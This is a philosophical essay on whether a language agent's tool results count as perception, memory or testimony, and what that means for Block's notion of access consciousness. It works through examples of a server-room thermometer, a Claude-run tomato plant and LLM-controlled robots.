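# Are Tool Results Perception, Memory or Testimony for a Language Agent?

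## Tool results and access consciousness

A language agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and use what they return. The tools may search the web, run code, read a sensor or open a file. What a tool returns is called a tool result, and it is added to the text from which the model produces its next words. A person can get information by perceiving it, remembering it or being told it, and philosophers have long-standing accounts of each. A tool result resembles all three in some respects, and nobody has settled which account describes it best. The answer bears on access consciousness, which is roughly the availability of content for reasoning, report and the control of action. The question arises even if language agents have no experiences.

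Suppose an office uses such an agent to look after its computers, and a staff member types "How warm is the server room?" The agent calls a tool that reads a thermometer on the server-room wall, receives a reading of 31 °C, and answers that the room is at 31 °C and that somebody should check the cooling.

### One tool call, step by step

The model only produces text, continuing its input one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition of an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, the program around the model. The harness does everything else. It assembles the prompt, processes the model's answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of the state of the task.

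Before anyone asks about the server room, the harness puts a description of each tool into the context, which is all the text and images the model can draw on at a given step. The description gives the tool's name, a line on what it does and the inputs it takes. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, Claude receives this description and later the result, but never the tool's code. So the agent has no information about how old the thermometer is, or whether it hangs next to a vent, unless the person who wrote the description included it.

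OpenAI has published the exact format that its gpt-oss models use, so we can follow a tool call almost token by token. OpenAI's example is about the weather in San Francisco, but a call about the server room would follow the same steps. The question is in a message labeled "user". The model first writes a line of reasoning saying that it needs the temperature tool. Then it opens a message to the tool, writes the inputs in a fixed format (here just the name of the room) and ends with a special token that signals a call. The harness stops generation at that token, and the model computes nothing until the result arrives.

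The harness now runs the tool. It passes the name of the room to the code that reads the thermometer, and the code returns a number. The model, as Anthropic puts it, "never runs anything on its own". The harness adds the number to the context as a new message and runs the model again on the whole text, including the instructions, the question, the reasoning, the call and the reading. The model then produces either an answer or another call, and if it makes another call, the loop repeats. For web searches, Anthropic runs this loop on its own servers, and the model may search and read several times before the developer's program receives anything.

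Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as "memory-less functions". Nothing carries over from one run to the next except what the harness puts back into the context, so the people who write harnesses have a good deal of control over what information an agent can use. OpenAI, for instance, tells developers to drop the model's earlier reasoning once it has given a final answer, but to keep the reasoning that led to a tool call, because the model needs it to continue from the result.

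The new message also needs a role tag, which marks whether a stretch of context comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. In OpenAI's format, the tool's own name serves as the role. The roles also determine which instructions take priority in a conflict, and tools rank last, below the system, the developer, the user and the model's own earlier output. Anthropic's interface has no separate role for tools. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the developer's program returns the result in a special block inside a message with the role "user", directly after the call and with a matching identifier. The block can hold text (the example is "15 degrees"), an image or a document, and a flag marks errors. This does not show that Claude treats a tool as a user, because the block still separates the result from anything a person typed, and the model's own input may differ from the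 interface that developers write to. The role tag alone does not settle what sort of source a tool is.

### Weights, context and outside stores

The 31 °C reading was on the thermometer before it was in the context, and it was never in the model's training data. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* between knowledge encoded in a model's weights, data in its context, and persistent external sources such as documents and databases.

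The weights are the model's trained parameters, and they hold what it learned in training. From them, the model can say that server rooms should be cool and that 31 °C is warm for one, but they cannot contain this afternoon's temperature. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for developers, saying that general-knowledge questions need no tool but questions about current prices, today's weather or the contents of a private database do. Before the call, the context holds the question and the tool's description, and the call adds the reading. Everything else, such as the thermometer, a log of last week's readings and the web, is outside the weights and the context, and the model can reach it only through a call.

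A tool call copies something from outside into the context and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) contrast in-context methods, which are temporary and exist entirely in the prompt, with further training, which changes the weights permanently. If the harness clears the context, the agent loses the result unless something has saved it to an outside store.

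The distinction matters in practice as well as in philosophy, because an agent's answer does not show which source it came from. A model that skipped the tool call could still write "The server room is at 21 °C", which is a plausible temperature for server rooms in general but gives no information about this one.

### What Block meant by access

The term "access consciousness" comes from the philosopher Ned Block. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argued that people use the one word "consciousness" for several different things and then reason from one to another without noticing. Phenomenal consciousness is experience: a state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. Block offers no definition beyond rough synonyms and examples, such as seeing, hearing and being in pain, and does not regard that as an embarrassment. Access consciousness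 he does define. A state is access-conscious if, in virtue of one's having it, a representation of its content is

1. poised for use as a premise in reasoning,
2. poised for the rational control of action, and
3. poised for the rational control of speech.

The conditions are jointly sufficient, though Block does not think all of them are necessary. He drops the speech condition for creatures without language because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. It is easy to picture the agent in the office meeting all three conditions. It can use the reading as a premise (31 °C is above the safe limit, so the cooling may have failed), act on it by calling the tool that starts the spare air conditioner, and report it in its answer to the question.

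The word "rational" excludes cases such as blindsight, which some people have after damage to the primary visual cortex. They insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when an experimenter presses them to say whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they guess reliably. Information about the line affects what they say, but Block denies that they have access to it, because a patient cannot use it as a premise until he has heard and believed his own guess. Block then imagines a "superblindsighter", who has learned to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is a line pops into his thoughts without any visual experience of it. He would have access without experience. As an example of experience without access, Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. According to Block,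 she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

On this account, a state is access-conscious because of what a representation of its content does in a system, so one can ask about access in a piece of software without first deciding whether the software feels anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that its results could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness in language models, but that they do not bear directly on phenomenal consciousness. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, an abridged and revised version of the 1995 paper, Block reports an objection from John Searle and Tyler Burge that a creature with access and no experience would not be conscious in any sense. He has some sympathy with the objection, but replies that access can be a kind of consciousness even if it depends on experience in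 the background, as a parquet floor is a floor even though it needs another floor beneath it. A reader who sides with Searle and Burge can take "access consciousness", as applied to agents, to name a functional property, and what follows will still apply.

The revised paper also changes the definition. A representation is now access-conscious if it is "broadcast for free use in reasoning and for direct 'rational' control of action", with reporting counted as a kind of action. Two criticisms led to the change. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed "directly available for global control", which avoids listing kinds of control, but Block found this too generous because even a slug might have representations directly available to control its few resources. The second criticism was that both Chalmers's "available" and Block's earlier term "poised" are dispositional. Like "fragile", they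 describe what would happen under certain conditions, whereas experience is something that actually happens. Block reasoned that if access is to be the information-processing counterpart of experience, it should also be something that happens, as broadcasting is.

The word "direct" matters for agents. Before the call, the temperature of the server room is available to the agent only in the loose sense that one call would fetch it, just as a library's contents are available to anyone with a library card. Neither Block nor Chalmers means anything so weak, so information still in an outside store does not count as directly available, however quick the call.

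Block took the word "broadcast" from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, calls it perhaps the leading current theory of consciousness in cognitive neuroscience. On this theory, the brain has many specialised unconscious processes and a central workspace of limited capacity, which gathers information from them and makes it available to them all. Whatever enters the workspace is conscious. When a technician glances at a thermometer, the number enters her workspace, and the processes that handle speech, planning and movement can all use it. Chalmers reports a common view that standard language models have no such workspace, though he thinks developers could add one. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a small set of internal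 patterns, the J-space, which they compared to a global workspace.

### In the context, but not yet accessed

One can reasonably argue that a tool result becomes access-conscious as soon as the harness inserts it into the context. The model takes its whole context as input at every step, so it needs no further call to retrieve the result. A narrow workspace may also be peculiar to brains. Chalmers points out that the human brain needs a selective clearing-house to avoid overload, whereas a high-capacity AI system might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems at once, and so might be conscious of much more than a person is. On that view, the context would be a very large workspace.

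Block's definitions concern a representation of a content and what that representation does inside the system, but the context is input to the system. For the agent to have access to the temperature, the model has to represent the characters "31" internally as the temperature of that room, and this representation has to be free to affect whatever the model goes on to infer, write or call. This presumably usually happens, but inserting the result into the context doesn't guarantee it.

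Engineers have a practical version of the same worry. Arunkumar and colleagues note that putting ever more text into the context "scales poorly with irrelevant history", which is one reason designers still fetch selected passages rather than pasting in everything they have. An agent whose harness has inserted the reading followed by two hundred pages of server logs may well answer less reliably than an agent given the reading alone, which would not happen if presence in the context were enough for use.

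An agent could also have something like blindsight. Suppose the temperature reading is in the context and makes the model more likely to recommend a check on the cooling, but the model replies that it has no figure when asked for the temperature. The result would then have influenced the output without being available as a premise or for report. Whether language models behave this way with tool results is an empirical question, but the case is coherent, which is enough to show that influence on the output is weaker than access.

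Block's two definitions also lead to different conclusions here. Suppose the user goes on to ask about a jammed printer while the server-room reading is still in the context. In the 1995 sense, the reading may well still be access-conscious, because it is poised for use if the user asks about overheating. In the later sense, it is access-conscious only if the model is actually broadcasting it while writing about printers, which seems much less likely. Block allowed from the start that a thought accessible now may not be accessible later, just as his car is accessible to him now but will not be when his wife has it. An agent's access to a tool result can likewise change from step to step, even though the text in the context stays the same.

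Block regards reportability as often the best practical guide to access consciousness, and for agents it is at least easy to test. If the thermometer reads 21 °C and the agent reports 21 °C, the figure could have come from the weights rather than the context. A reading of 33.7 °C is a better test, because a model is very unlikely to guess it. Anyone can also check the agent's report with a second thermometer, whereas nobody has an independent check on a model's reports about its own consciousness. Chalmers recounts how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine got the LaMDA 2 system to affirm that it was sentient, and how a tester then put almost the same question to GPT-3 with the word "not" added and got answers on both sides, including "Yes, I'm not sentient".

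### What engineers call a tool result

People who build agents have not agreed on a word for tool results. ReAct, a 2022 method that many later agents build on, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Arunkumar and colleagues write out its run as a repeating sequence of observation, thought and action. A tool result in this scheme is an observation, a word for something perceived. In their October 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues still describe the harness as looping through "reasoning, acting, and observing".

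Sander and colleagues list "records of tool invocations" together with recent conversation and the agent's own past thoughts, and say that people commonly call this material short-term or working memory. Under the heading "Perception and Action", they also describe tools as the agent's interface to its environment, through which it receives the output of a call. The same 31 °C is thus both an input from the environment and part of a record that the agent keeps. Chalmers makes a similar division. He counts database queries and code execution as actions that extend a language model, and describes the recirculation of past inputs as a limited form of memory.

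Arunkumar and colleagues go further towards a formal answer, and it is instructive that the formalism does not decide the matter either. They treat perception, memory, and actions and tools as separate components of an agent, and add a fourth for its assigned role or persona. Perception is a function that takes the state of the environment and yields a partial observation. Memory then changes at each step according to

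$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1},\ O_t,\ Z_{t-1},\ E_{t-1})$$

Here M is the agent's memory, O the new observation, Z the reasoning from the previous step, and E the environment's feedback on the last action. The function μ combines them. The thermometer reading is an observation, O, because it is a partial view of the state of the server room, and it is feedback, E, because it came back when the agent acted. In the survey, feedback enters both the next perception and the next memory update, so a single reading has two routes into M. The survey also treats retrieval, the fetching of relevant documents into the context, as part of the memory update. The agent would then be recalling a passage it has never come across before, by an author it has never dealt with.

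The conversational format suggests that the agent has been told something, which the terms "observation" and "memory" do not. The result arrives as a message with a role tag, and in OpenAI's case also with a sender and a place in an order of authority. Anthropic's summary of the loop for developers uses the language of testimony: "the model asks, you execute, you report back, the model continues."

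Engineers use these labels to organise software, and each describes a tool result accurately in one respect. "Observation" fits where the reading came from, "memory" fits where the harness keeps it, and "report" fits the form in which it arrives. The labels conflict only when we ask what content the agent has access to and what would justify relying on it. If the agent perceives the temperature, it reasons from the premise that the room is at 31 °C. If it receives the temperature as testimony from the tool, its first premise is only that the tool gives 31 °C, and it needs a reason, or at least a readiness, to trust the tool before it can conclude anything about the room. If it remembers the temperature, its premise is about the room when the reading came in, and may be out of date.

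Suppose the thermometer jammed last Tuesday and has returned 31 °C ever since. If tool results are perception, the agent has something like an illusion. If they are testimony, it has believed an unreliable source, and we can ask whether it should have known better. If they are memory, its record may be a faithful copy of what the tool returned, so the error came earlier, in whatever the agent took in before it had anything to remember.

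## How perception, memory and testimony differ

Suppose the office cools its server room partly with outside air, and the agent may open the vents whenever the outside air is below 22 °C. The agent calls a tool, receives the string "21.4 °C" and opens the vents. The tool may have just read a thermometer on the outside wall, or it may have fetched a web page about the town's weather. It may also have run a script that averages the last three entries in a temperature log, or opened a note that the agent saved yesterday. The model receives the same seven characters in each case, and only the rest of the context differs, mainly the call the agent just made. So whether the string is a perception, a memory or a piece of testimony must depend on something outside the string, either how it reached the agent or what entitles the agent to rely on it.

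Philosophers developed their tests for people and animals, and much of the debate concerns the border between perception and cognition, where cognition includes remembering and imagining as well as thinking. *Border Disputes* (Clarke and Beck, 2023) surveys five ways of drawing that border. One appeals to what perceiving is like, which is no use for a system that may have no experiences. Two others rely on the fact that perception resists belief: the equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Resistance to belief cannot sort the four routes, because every line of text in the agent's context has it, including tool results and the user's question. If the agent learns that the thermometer is broken, for example, "21.4 °C" stays in the context, although the agent can stop believing it. The remaining two ways appeal to stimulus-dependence and format.

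### Present stimulation

In *Between Perception and Thought*, Jacob Beck defends a test he first proposed in 2018 for distinguishing perception from thought. Present stimulation of the senses sustains a perception, whereas a thought can occur without it. A person cannot see Times Square with her eyes closed, but she can remember it or think about it. Beck means proximal stimulation, such as the light on the retina, not the buildings that reflect it. Because present stimulation does not sustain a hallucination, he defines the test in terms of function. A hallucination still counts as perceptual if it comes from a capacity whose successful use depends on present stimulation, just as a basketball shot is still a shot when it misses.

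To apply this test to an agent, we have to decide what its proximal stimulus is. This is awkward even for people, and *On the Boundary Between Perception and Cognition* raises the question about signals that reach the visual cortex directly. One candidate for the agent is the text in its context. The model rereads this text at every step, so the text sustains the model's representation of "21.4 °C" somewhat as light sustains seeing. But the user's question and the model's own earlier reasoning are also text in the context, and they are reread in the same way. On this reading, the agent would be perceiving its own reasoning, and the test would count everything in the context as perceived.

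The other candidate is the outside air acting on the sensor. The air determines what the thermometer tool returns at the moment of the call, but it doesn't affect that result afterwards. If the sun then warms the wall to 24 °C, the context still contains "21.4 °C".

Beck uses the same distinction between starting a state and sustaining it to answer an objection from Block's *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). Block points to judgments that merely put a present perception into concepts, such as judging "that is red" while looking at a tomato. These judgments are cognition, yet they seem to depend on the stimulus as much as the perception does. Beck replies that the stimulus starts such a judgment but doesn't sustain it, because a person can close her eyes and go on judging that the tomato is red. By that standard, the thermometer result is more like a judgment than a perception.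 The agent would come closer to perceiving if its harness read the sensor again before every step and overwrote the old reading.

The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that the strict standard excludes some very short-lived forms of visual memory. One keeps a detailed trace of a scene for up to half a second, and another bridges eye movements of 30 to 50 milliseconds. Burge thinks it "clearly unacceptable" to count these as cognition. Clarke and Beck suggest that a defender might widen the window of time in which stimulation counts as present, but they admit that this would be hard to do without being arbitrary. For the agent, a natural width would depend on how fast the measured quantity changes. The temperature outside hardly changes in a few seconds, so a reading a few seconds old is as good as a current one for deciding about the vents. With this wider window, the thermometer result meets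 the standard. The note from yesterday clearly does not, and whether the weather page and the log do depends on how recently somebody's sensor took the measurements.

Beck has since loosened the test in another respect. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn had objected that the 2018 version made perception free of concepts by definition, when whether the visual system uses them should be an empirical question. In work with Casey O'Callaghan, Beck now treats perception and cognition as overlapping collections of capacities. A capacity can work perceptually on one occasion, when a stimulus is driving it, and cognitively on another. This version suits language agents better than the original, because a model presumably uses the same understanding of numerals and units to interpret a live reading and an old note.

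### Digits and columns of mercury

Block distinguishes perception from thought by their format, meaning the structure of a representation rather than its content. He argues that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional, while thought typically has a more language-like structure. Concepts, in his sense, are elements used in reasoning, problem-solving and deciding, and propositions are structures made up of concepts.

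"Iconic" has a fairly exact meaning here. An iconic representation varies with the world in a way that is sensitive to the degree of difference, and relations among the represented things have counterparts among the representations. A column of mercury does this, since a larger rise in temperature produces a proportionally larger rise in the column. A string of digits does not, because the amount of change in the string does not correspond to the amount of change in the air temperature. Going from 21.4 to 21.5 changes one digit, while going from 19.9 to 20.0, also a tenth of a degree, changes all three. Block allows iconic representations to change in steps, so the fact that digits do so is not what disqualifies them.

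Block argues that perception is nonpropositional because it lacks logical structure. A person can see a ball as blue, but not as "not blue" or "blue or red". A tool result could easily have this structure, as in "not above 22 °C" or "21.4 °C or sensor fault".

One objection to the format test is that some thinking is iconic. Beck's example is the long-tailed hummingbird, which often flies more than half a kilometre for nectar and must arrive after the flower has refilled but before a competitor gets there. To time its visits, the bird needs to combine the rate at which a flower refills with the time since it last emptied it, and experimenters using artificial flowers found that hummingbirds do optimise their visits in this way. Beck argues that the bird does this with iconic representations of quantity, and that it cannot be perceiving the nectar, which is far beyond the range of its senses.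 *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) similarly objects that much of cognition depends on iconic representations.

Quilty-Dunn, by contrast, argues that some perception is conceptual, and cites an experiment with written words by Gordon and Irwin. People saw two objects on a screen, one with the word "apple" and the other with "bread". The words disappeared, the objects moved, and a picture appeared on one of them. People were quicker to confirm that a picture of an apple matched one of the words when it appeared on the object that had carried the word "apple". Apparently they had attached the abstract kind, and not just the look of the letters, to a moving object. Block's side can reply that people make this connection after perception.

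The test is also hard to apply to a machine. Block takes his evidence from living creatures and almost entirely from vision. He leaves the sense of temperature aside and says he is less certain about robots. The test concerns the representation inside the agent, not the string the tool returned, and a model might encode 21.4 internally as a position on something like a scale. But that alone would not mean that the agent perceives temperature. Beck notes that Arabic numerals activate an iconic sense of number in people, yet seeing the numeral "1" is not seeing the number one, just as reading the word "red" is not seeing red. The string is also the same on all four routes, so the test gives no reason to call it a perception on one and not on the others.

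### Keeping a content and its warrant

Neither test separates memory from testimony. To do that, we need to ask what would justify the agent in relying on the figure. *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, by David James Barnett, gives an example. A detective concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed the murder. Later, when he can no longer recall the clues, he reports his conclusion to the chief of police. Barnett holds that if the detective's belief is still justified, it is justified by the clues. The chief never had the clues, so his belief depends on his reasons for trusting the detective.

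Burge defended a view of this kind about memory in 1997, replying to critics of a 1993 paper. On the preservative view, memory keeps a content together with whatever warrant it had when the person acquired it, and adds no warrant of its own. A person who remembers a conclusion doesn't need an argument from the premise that her memory is reliable. If her original grounds were bad, remembering the conclusion cannot improve them.

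The philosopher Jennifer Lackey replied in 2005 that memory can also generate justification. Suppose that yesterday, when the agent wrote "21.4 °C", it had a message from a technician warning that the thermometer was faulty, so it was not justified in believing the figure. The technician has since withdrawn the warning, which concerned a different sensor. If the agent relies on the stored figure today as a record of yesterday's temperature, it seems to be justified. A defender of preservation can answer that the reading was always a good ground for the belief, that the warning merely overrode it, and that memory therefore only preserved that ground. It is not obvious who is right, but both sides agree that the agent cannot remember a figure it has never come across before.

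This requirement matters even when a script uses only the agent's own records. Suppose the agent recorded three log entries itself, 20.9, 21.3 and 22.0, and the script averages them. The result, 21.4, appears nowhere in the log. Because the script has derived new content from remembered material, its result is closer to a conclusion than to a memory.

The note raises a different difficulty. Yesterday the agent learned that the air outside was 21.4 °C at that time. If the note is undated, the agent can easily misread it as saying that the air is 21.4 °C now, which is a different claim. Dating the note prevents this mistake but leaves the question of what warrants the agent in believing it, since Barnett thinks that someone who reads his own forgotten conclusion in an old diary is in the chief's position, not the detective's.

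Memory can also preserve what a person never perceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) distinguishes episodic memory, roughly memory of events in one's own past, from semantic memory, which holds facts about the world. A person can remember that a colleague spoke at a workshop in Rome without having attended it. So if the agent copied yesterday's figure from a weather page, the note may preserve testimony, and an agent that relies on it depends on both memory and testimony.

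### Taking a source's word

Testimony is information that someone accepts on the word of a source. Barnett defends what he calls the naive theory of testimony. On this theory, a hearer starts only from the fact that the source says something, and she is justified in believing what the source says only if she is justified in thinking the source sincere and reliable.

Philosophers disagree about where this further justification comes from. Reductionists, of whom David Hume is often regarded as the classic example, trace it to perception and induction, through which people find that certain sources tend to be right. Their opponents think this requirement is too strict and that a hearer may trust a source by default. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, roughly, a person may accept something that she understands and that is presented to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. On the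 reductionist view, an agent would need some record of the weather page's accuracy before opening the vents, while on a default-trust view it could open them unless something looked wrong. Barnett's theory is compatible with either view, provided that default trust means an entitlement to regard one's sources as reliable.

A separate dispute is whether a hearer's justification depends on the source's actual quality or only on what the hearer can tell about it. Barnett imagines that Sherlock and Clouseau each make a claim to someone who has no evidence that either is the better detective. Sherlock is reliable and has good reasons for his claim, while Clouseau is unreliable and has no good reasons. On the naive theory, the hearer's two beliefs are equally justified. A reliabilist, who thinks that justification depends on how dependable the source really is, says that only the belief from Sherlock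 is justified. On a third position, which Barnett calls transmissivism, the source's own justification passes to the hearer along with the belief, so Sherlock's reasons justify her belief even though she doesn't have those reasons herself. Barnett reads Burge as committed to this position, but admits that the passage where Burge comes closest to stating it is equivocal.

The choice of theory matters for tool results because these theories do not all cover the same sources. Reliabilism applies to instruments (Barnett mentions fuel gauges and thermometers), so an accurate thermometer can justify a belief whether or not anyone regards its reading as testimony. Transmissivism requires a source with beliefs and reasons of its own. A meteorologist who writes a weather page has these and a thermometer doesn't, even though both can give "21.4 °C". On the naive theory, as Barnett applies it to ordinary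 cases, the source's sincerity also matters, but a thermometer can't be sincere or insincere, and perhaps neither can a page that no person wrote.

### The tests applied

The table shows the outcome of each test at the moment the tool result arrives. For stimulus-dependence, it uses the looser standard, which requires present conditions to control the result only at the time of the call.

| Route | Do present conditions control it? | Is it iconic? | Does it preserve a content the agent had? | Does it rest on a source's word? |
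|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer tool | Yes | No | No | Only if an instrument can give its word |
| Weather page | Only through someone else's sensor, perhaps hours ago | No | No | Yes, if a person or organisation stands behind it |
| Script averaging a log | No, past conditions do | No | No, the average is new | Perhaps for the entries, but not for the arithmetic |
| Note saved yesterday | No | No | Yes, if the agent reads it as yesterday's figure | Yes, if a past self counts as a source |

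The format column has the same entry in all four rows, so format does not distinguish the routes. The causal tests do, because they depend on whether present conditions or the agent's own past produced the result. By these tests, the thermometer result counts as perception, because the air outside controls it and the agent did not have it before. By the format test, it counts as thought, because it is a numeral and a unit.

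Clarke and Beck report that some philosophers regard the border between perception and thought as a confused relic of pre-scientific thinking, probably mainly because other accounts of it seem to fail. Beck's less drastic explanation is that the two tests mark different borders. Stimulus-dependence separates perception from everything else in the mind, while format separates propositional thought from everything below it, including perception, imagery and the hummingbird's calculations. A state can then be on the perceptual side of one border and the thinking side of the other without contradiction.

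The closest human counterpart to such a state is the perceptual judgment, which Block raised as an objection to Beck. A technician who puts her hand out of the window and thinks "it's warm" has a conceptual state that the air has just produced. But she also has the feeling of warmth on which she based the judgment, while the agent has only the judgment-like part.

Experiments on vision suggest that perception holds more detail than people can use at once. Victor Lamme's laboratory in Amsterdam showed people a ring of eight rectangles for one second, then a blank screen, then a second ring in which one rectangle might have turned. People could keep track of about four rectangles if a line pointing to one of them appeared only with the second ring, but six or seven if the line appeared during the blank. Block takes this to show that perception has a higher capacity than cognition. A string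 like "21.4 °C" has no such extra detail, so the agent must make another call to find out whether the sensor was in direct sunlight.

The disagreement also affects whether the agent needs support for trusting the tool. Philosophers often hold that perceptions justify beliefs without needing justification themselves. If present causal control is enough for this status, the agent may take the thermometer's figure at face value unless it has reason for doubt. If the status depends on the rich, nonconceptual state behind a human judgment, the agent has no such state, and its trust in the tool needs support, as the police chief's trust in the detective does. The second answer seems safer for a bare numeral. The causal test shows that the figure is current, which matters, but not that it is correct.

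### Origin and access

All of this may make no difference to whether the agent has access to the temperature. Block's 1995 definition sets no condition on how a content came to be poised for use. The technician has access to the figure whether she read it off the thermometer, remembered it or heard it from a colleague. Daniel Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* defends the emphasis on being poised. As Block reports it, Stoljar's definition adds that the content must be poised because the subject attends to it, which also concerns what the subject does with the content rather than its source.

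In people, whether a state is a perception can affect access to it, because a perception may lack the concepts that access requires. Block argues that infants between about six and eleven months see colours but have no colour concepts. They look less and less at a screen that keeps showing one colour and more again when the colour changes, yet they cannot reason with what they see. Block concludes that they experience colour without having access to it, although he concedes that there is no direct evidence that infant colour perception is conscious. Adults can conceptualise their perceptions, but Block holds that it is a conceptualised judgment, not the perception itself, that is access-conscious in the full sense of actually being used in thought. A text result is already in words and numerals, so an agent is unlikely to lack access to it for want of concepts. The same is true of all four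 routes.

It is rational to open the vents on a live reading and not on yesterday's note, but this doesn't make access depend on origin. The word "rational" in Block's condition excludes the blindsight patient's prompted guesses, not bad premises. If it is now 27 °C outside and the agent opens the vents because it takes the note to be current, it has reasoned from a false premise to which it had full access. The origin determines which premise the agent ought to have had, and the agent can work that out only if it has access to the origin too. If a harness deletes old calls to save space and keeps their results, the agent can still report 21.4 °C and act on it, but it may no longer be able to tell whether that is the temperature now or yesterday's.

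## A sensor reading

Of the four ways an agent might get the figure "21.4 °C", the thermometer tool has the best claim to be perception, because the air at the sensor determines what the tool returns. Robots provide two more results of this kind. When a robot arm drops an object it was trying to lift, the arm's control software can return the word "failure" to the language model running the robot, and the robot's camera can return a picture. If none of these is perception, probably no tool result is.

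### A tomato plant and two robots

In Boise, Idaho, the developer Martin DeVido put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a tomato plant named Sol. HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* reports that for over two months the system recorded temperature, humidity, soil conditions and carbon dioxide every 15 to 30 minutes. According to a blog post, *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, Claude checked the readings at each interval and decided whether to turn on the grow light, the heat mat, the fan or the water pump. On one occasion it gave the plant 200 ml of water after comparing two soil probes. It also concluded from a camera picture that the plant had "healthy bushy foliage, no wilting".

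Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the announcement of a talk by DeVido, says that Claude kept a tomato plant alive for 100 days without human intervention, despite a crash on day 30. One plant isn't enough to tell whether Claude did better than a timer on the pump would have, but the result shows that a language model can act sensibly on sensor readings for months.

*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci et al., 2026) describes a system in which OpenAI's model o3 controls two robots, one with an arm that moves objects between tables and one that inspects plants outdoors. The model has tools for moving the robot, getting a snapshot of the surroundings, and listing any events since the last check. Separate software produces the snapshot from the robot's sensors as short statements, such as that a certain object is on table 1. After each action the model receives a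 status such as "success" or "failure", or a brief diagnosis, such as that a grasp is infeasible. Lima and colleagues consider this feedback critical because without it the model may invent a plausible but wrong explanation of what happened.

They ran demonstrations and did not measure success rates. In one, the model planned a grasp that would have driven the arm into the table, and a person pressed the emergency stop. The model checked for events, inferred that the arm could no longer move, and waited until the person released the stop. In a simulation with a fast-draining battery, it repeatedly broke off its rounds to recharge and then resumed where it had stopped. But it once put a box down on a table without checking again what was there, and there happened to still be room.

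### Current, caused by its object, and not up to the agent

A perception concerns what is there now, its object causes it, and the perceiver doesn't choose its content. The soil readings have all three features. They give the moisture at about the time of the call, and drier soil would have produced a different number. Claude can choose whether to call the tool but not what it returns, much as a person can choose whether to open her eyes but not what she sees.

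A failed grasp shows the third feature most clearly, because the result contradicts what the model planned. In the robot tests in *From Language to Action* (2026), models had to put all the objects away on a shelf. Many tried to include a large television, which the environment did not allow. Models often recovered from failed actions by replanning without human help, but smaller ones (around 24 billion parameters) could not produce coherent sequences of actions.

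However, a message from a person can also be current and outside the agent's control. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, consider a robot that fails to grasp an object, does not notice that it has fallen off the table, and keeps trying to pick it up. Their system calls a remote operator, who fixes the problem by steering the robot and then reports the outcome to the model in ordinary language. Suppose the operator reports that a cup is back on the table. The model gets this information through the operator's beliefs, and the operator could be mistaken or lying. If a weight sensor in the table had triggered the same sentence, nobody's beliefs would have been involved.

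The case for treating a sensor reading as perception depends mainly on the causal route by which it reached the model, which its wording may not reveal. In Inner Monologue, a 2022 system that Lima and colleagues consider the closest to their own, either vision models or a person described the scene, so the language model could receive something like a perception and a piece of testimony in the same form.

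### Yetman on text as a signal

Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that an agent can perceive a room by receiving a line of text about it, though one might object that nobody perceives a room that way. He is responding to the symbol grounding problem, according to which a system that handles only text can never develop meaningful representations of the world because it cannot perceive the world.

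Yetman holds that perception begins with receptivity to a source of signal, such as light waves, pressure waves or the airborne chemicals we smell. These count as sources because an agent receptive to their properties can, with further processing, perceive the world through them. He argues that text written by people carries enough information about the world to be such a source, and that recent language models are receptive to it. He says these two claims entail only that a system can ground its symbols without images or sound, not that language models are perceivers.

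The caveat matters because receptivity is only the first stage of perception. Photographic film, for example, is receptive to light but doesn't see. Anyone who claims that a language agent perceives the server room has to say what the "further processing" is and show that the model does it.

Yetman's argument also concerns text that people have written, but a thermometer tool's output comes from a machine. In one respect the argument is easier to make for the machine, since "31 °C" depends on the temperature of the room more strictly than most sentences depend on what they describe. But the string is informative to the model only because the model has learned from human writing what degrees and server rooms are. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) examines how closely the internal representations of models trained only on text match those of models trained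 on sensory data. A close match would support Yetman's claim about receptivity, but training could at most make the model receptive, and the signal from a particular room would still have to come from the reading.

The argument may also apply too broadly. If text in general is a source of perceptual signal, then so are the weather page and the user's question, and we would need another reason to treat the thermometer differently.

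### Already in words and numbers

Other software usually interprets a sensor reading before the model receives it. In Lima and colleagues' system, the outdoor robot's battery charge is a continuous quantity, but the model receives only "okay", "low" or "critical", according to preset thresholds. It receives the robot's position as the name of the nearest known place, or as "unknown". The practice is common. *Agentic IoT* (2026), a survey of agents connected to networks of devices, assigns this work to programs near the sensors, which turn raw messages into "structured observations" that agents can reason over.

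This limits what the agent has access to. From "low" it can infer that it should recharge, but not whether it has enough power to inspect one more plant on the way. Its premise already includes a designer's judgment about how much charge is too little. "Failure" also includes a judgment, and "infeasible grasp" is presumably a conclusion the motion-planning software reached without using a sensor at that point.

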